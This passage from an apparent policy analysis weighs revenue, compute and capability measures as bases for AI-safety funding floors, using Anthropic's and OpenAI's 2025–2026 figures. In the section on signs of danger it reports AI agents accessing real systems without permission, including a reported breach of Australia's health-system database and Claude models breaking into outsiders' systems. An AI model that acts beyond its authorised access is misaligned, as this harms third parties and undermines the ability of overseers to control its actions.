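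Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic gives no power figures for its computing, so the quantity is a guess. The guess is based on the assumption that computing per dollar improved 1.5-fold a year, the long-run average given earlier, for the 18 months between the middle of the first quarter and the middle of the last. The lower figure is also based on the assumption that Anthropic paid a 50% premium for its $5 billion of short-term compute. Converting the result into effective compute would raise it to between 8,000 and 10,000 if efficiency improved threefold a year, and to between 24,000 and 28,000 if it improved sixfold.

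Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at around 50 minutes. METR gives three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026. A $50 million floor indexed to the time horizon would have risen to $680 million a quarter on the lowest value, $4.3 billion on the middle one and more than $16 billion on the highest, which is nearly as much as Anthropic's total spending in the third quarter of 2026.

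The ECI can't go in the table because it has no true zero. The frontier rose from 150 points with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 169, by ptd's figure, with GPT-6 Astra about 13 months later. At the usual 15 points a year, it would have been at about 141 in January 2025, so the rise over the whole period is about 28 points.

The effect of a 19-point rise on a floor depends on the schedule. Under the invented schedule that requires 5% of compute at a score of 150 and one percentage point more for every five points of score, the share would have risen to 8.8%. Applied to Anthropic's compute spending, the floor would have grown from $103 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $868 million a year later. It would have been 8.5 times as large, compared with 4.8 times for a constant share of compute spending and 12 times for a constant share of revenue. A steeper schedule could easily have made the floor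 grow faster than a constant share of revenue.

### Signs of danger over the same period

OpenAI's own ratings come closest to an official danger level. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company rated cyber capability "High" in February 2026 and raised the rating to "Critical", the framework's higher level, in September.

The UK's AI Security Institute also found that completed attacks doubled between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. Both checkpoints came from the same project, so neither revenue nor yearly research spending could have reflected the change.

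AI agents also accessed real systems without permission. BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO* cites a report that an OpenAI model breached Australia's health-system database. Claude models also broke into outsiders' systems. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy record, complained that the company had sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, calling these incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". thezvi reproduces the complaint and Amodei's long reply, which also says that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

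None of these indexes measures risk itself. OpenAI's levels and the simulated networks measure what a model can do, but risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. Amodei's reply gives an example. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June. In between, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence, and he says many companies secured their systems in that time. If he is right, releasing the models generally in June was less dangerous than doing so in February would have been, even though their capability was the same.

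Incident counts depend on how many agents are running and how hard anyone looks for incidents. If developers run ten times as many agents and incidents double, each agent has become 80% less likely to cause one, yet outsiders suffer twice as many. A company that investigates its logs carefully will also report more incidents than a careless one. A blocked attempt is evidence both that somebody wanted to do harm and that a safeguard worked.

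Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to Sacra. This is another possible sign, but the category combines dangerous misuse with breaches of commercial terms, and the estimate would fall if Anthropic stopped looking for violators.

Direct assessments of risk can be more reassuring than the warning signs. thezvi notes that METR questioned a risk report's methodology but still affirmed that the risk was low. This doesn't contradict the warning signs, because risk could have risen several-fold since early 2025 and still be low in late 2026. But it does mean that nobody can infer the size of the increase from any of those signs.

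### Ranking the developers

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and EconoTimes report that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, which implies adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% in the same quarter implies costs of about $14.4 billion. The two companies may not make the same adjustments.

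| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | Anthropic |
| Adjusted operating costs | $14.4 billion | $20.9 billion | OpenAI |
| Floor at 5% of revenue | $850 million | $500 million | Anthropic |
| Floor at 5% of costs | $720 million | $1,045 million | OpenAI |

The choice between revenue and spending therefore determines which of the two owes more. Different treatment of cloud sales doesn't explain the reversal, because Anthropic's revenue stays higher under either adjustment. If OpenAI counted partner sales in full and these still added about a third, its revenue would be around $13 billion. If Anthropic instead deducted 17% for partner fees, its revenue would be around $14 billion.

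OpenAI is far ahead in number of users. Sacra puts ChatGPT at more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and PYMNTS reports that only about 8.5% of them pay. Anthropic has about 40 million smaller customers and nearly 12,000 large ones, though some of the large ones provide Claude to their own users.

Google and Meta would rank first on revenue and research spending if a rule counted the whole company. In 2024, Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion and spent $49 billion on research, while Meta had revenue of about $165 billion and spent $44 billion on research, according to its annual report. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, less than either company's research spending in 2024. However, Alphabet's and Meta's totals don't separate frontier AI from the rest of their businesses.

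The biggest spender doesn't seem to have the best model. In late October thezvi judged Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and thought Google's Argon, which was still under evaluation, was almost certainly not as good. This is one blogger's opinion, based partly on the lack of excited reactions to Argon, and he expected OpenAI's next models to challenge Opus 5.5. If he's right, the developer with the smallest research budget of the four had the best model. There was a similar mismatch between compute and capability in 2025, when GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 with far less training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates.

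xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, is hard to place for another reason. It rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all of them, according to Tom's Hardware. That comes to $37 billion a year, compared with the $21.8 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the 12 months to September 2026. An index of total compute would count these chips twice, once for each company. Counting only chips that a developer uses would assign them to Anthropic and move SpaceXAI well down the ranking. Google has the same problem with the TPUs it supplies.

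Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Sacra treats it as a sign that Chinese laboratories now compete on demanding agentic and reasoning tasks. American companies such as Fireworks host the model and charge for it, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on an earlier Kimi model. Moonshot would rank higher on parameters than on revenue, because much of the revenue from its models goes to other firms.

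### What the record can show

Revenue grew more than any other measure of Anthropic's size. It also depends on how a developer's models compare with its rivals', which has little to do with how dangerous they are. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter but by 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models having been weaker for a time relative to its rivals', when people were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's revenue growth meanwhile sped up. Under a revenue floor, some of Anthropic's obligations would in effect have moved to OpenAI, even though Anthropic's models had not become any less capable.

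Early 2026 was the most revealing period, because Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and considered them too dangerous to release. Its compute spending rose by only 15% that quarter, the smallest increase in the series, so a floor tied to compute spending would have hardly moved. Revenue more than doubled in the same quarter, so a revenue floor would have risen at the right time. But most of that growth must have come from other models, because Mythos-class models weren't on general sale.

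Contracts grew before spending did. Anthropic usually arranges computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have arranged much of what it was using in February 2026 between the summer of 2024 and early 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by June 2026. The roughly $70 billion due in the year to September 2027 is more than three times what it spent on compute in the previous 12 months.

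But the total value of a company's contracts would make a strange index. Press accounts of Anthropic's commitments ranged from the $450 billion of computing agreements in Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* to the $895.4 billion in the amended filing, depending on what each total included. Some payments run until 2045, and Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Payments due in the next 12 months would be a better measure than the total.

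This record doesn't contain enough evidence for the correlation test. Revenue, compute, time horizons and cyber ratings all rose together, but only unexpected changes count in the test. Seven quarters at one company include perhaps two such changes, the arrival of Mythos and the jump in short-term compute, and nobody knows how much safety work either required. A regulator could start collecting some of the missing evidence by requiring developers to file forecasts of their revenue, compute and test scores a year ahead. Comparing those forecasts with the results would show how unpredictable each index is, which is one of the two things the test depends on.
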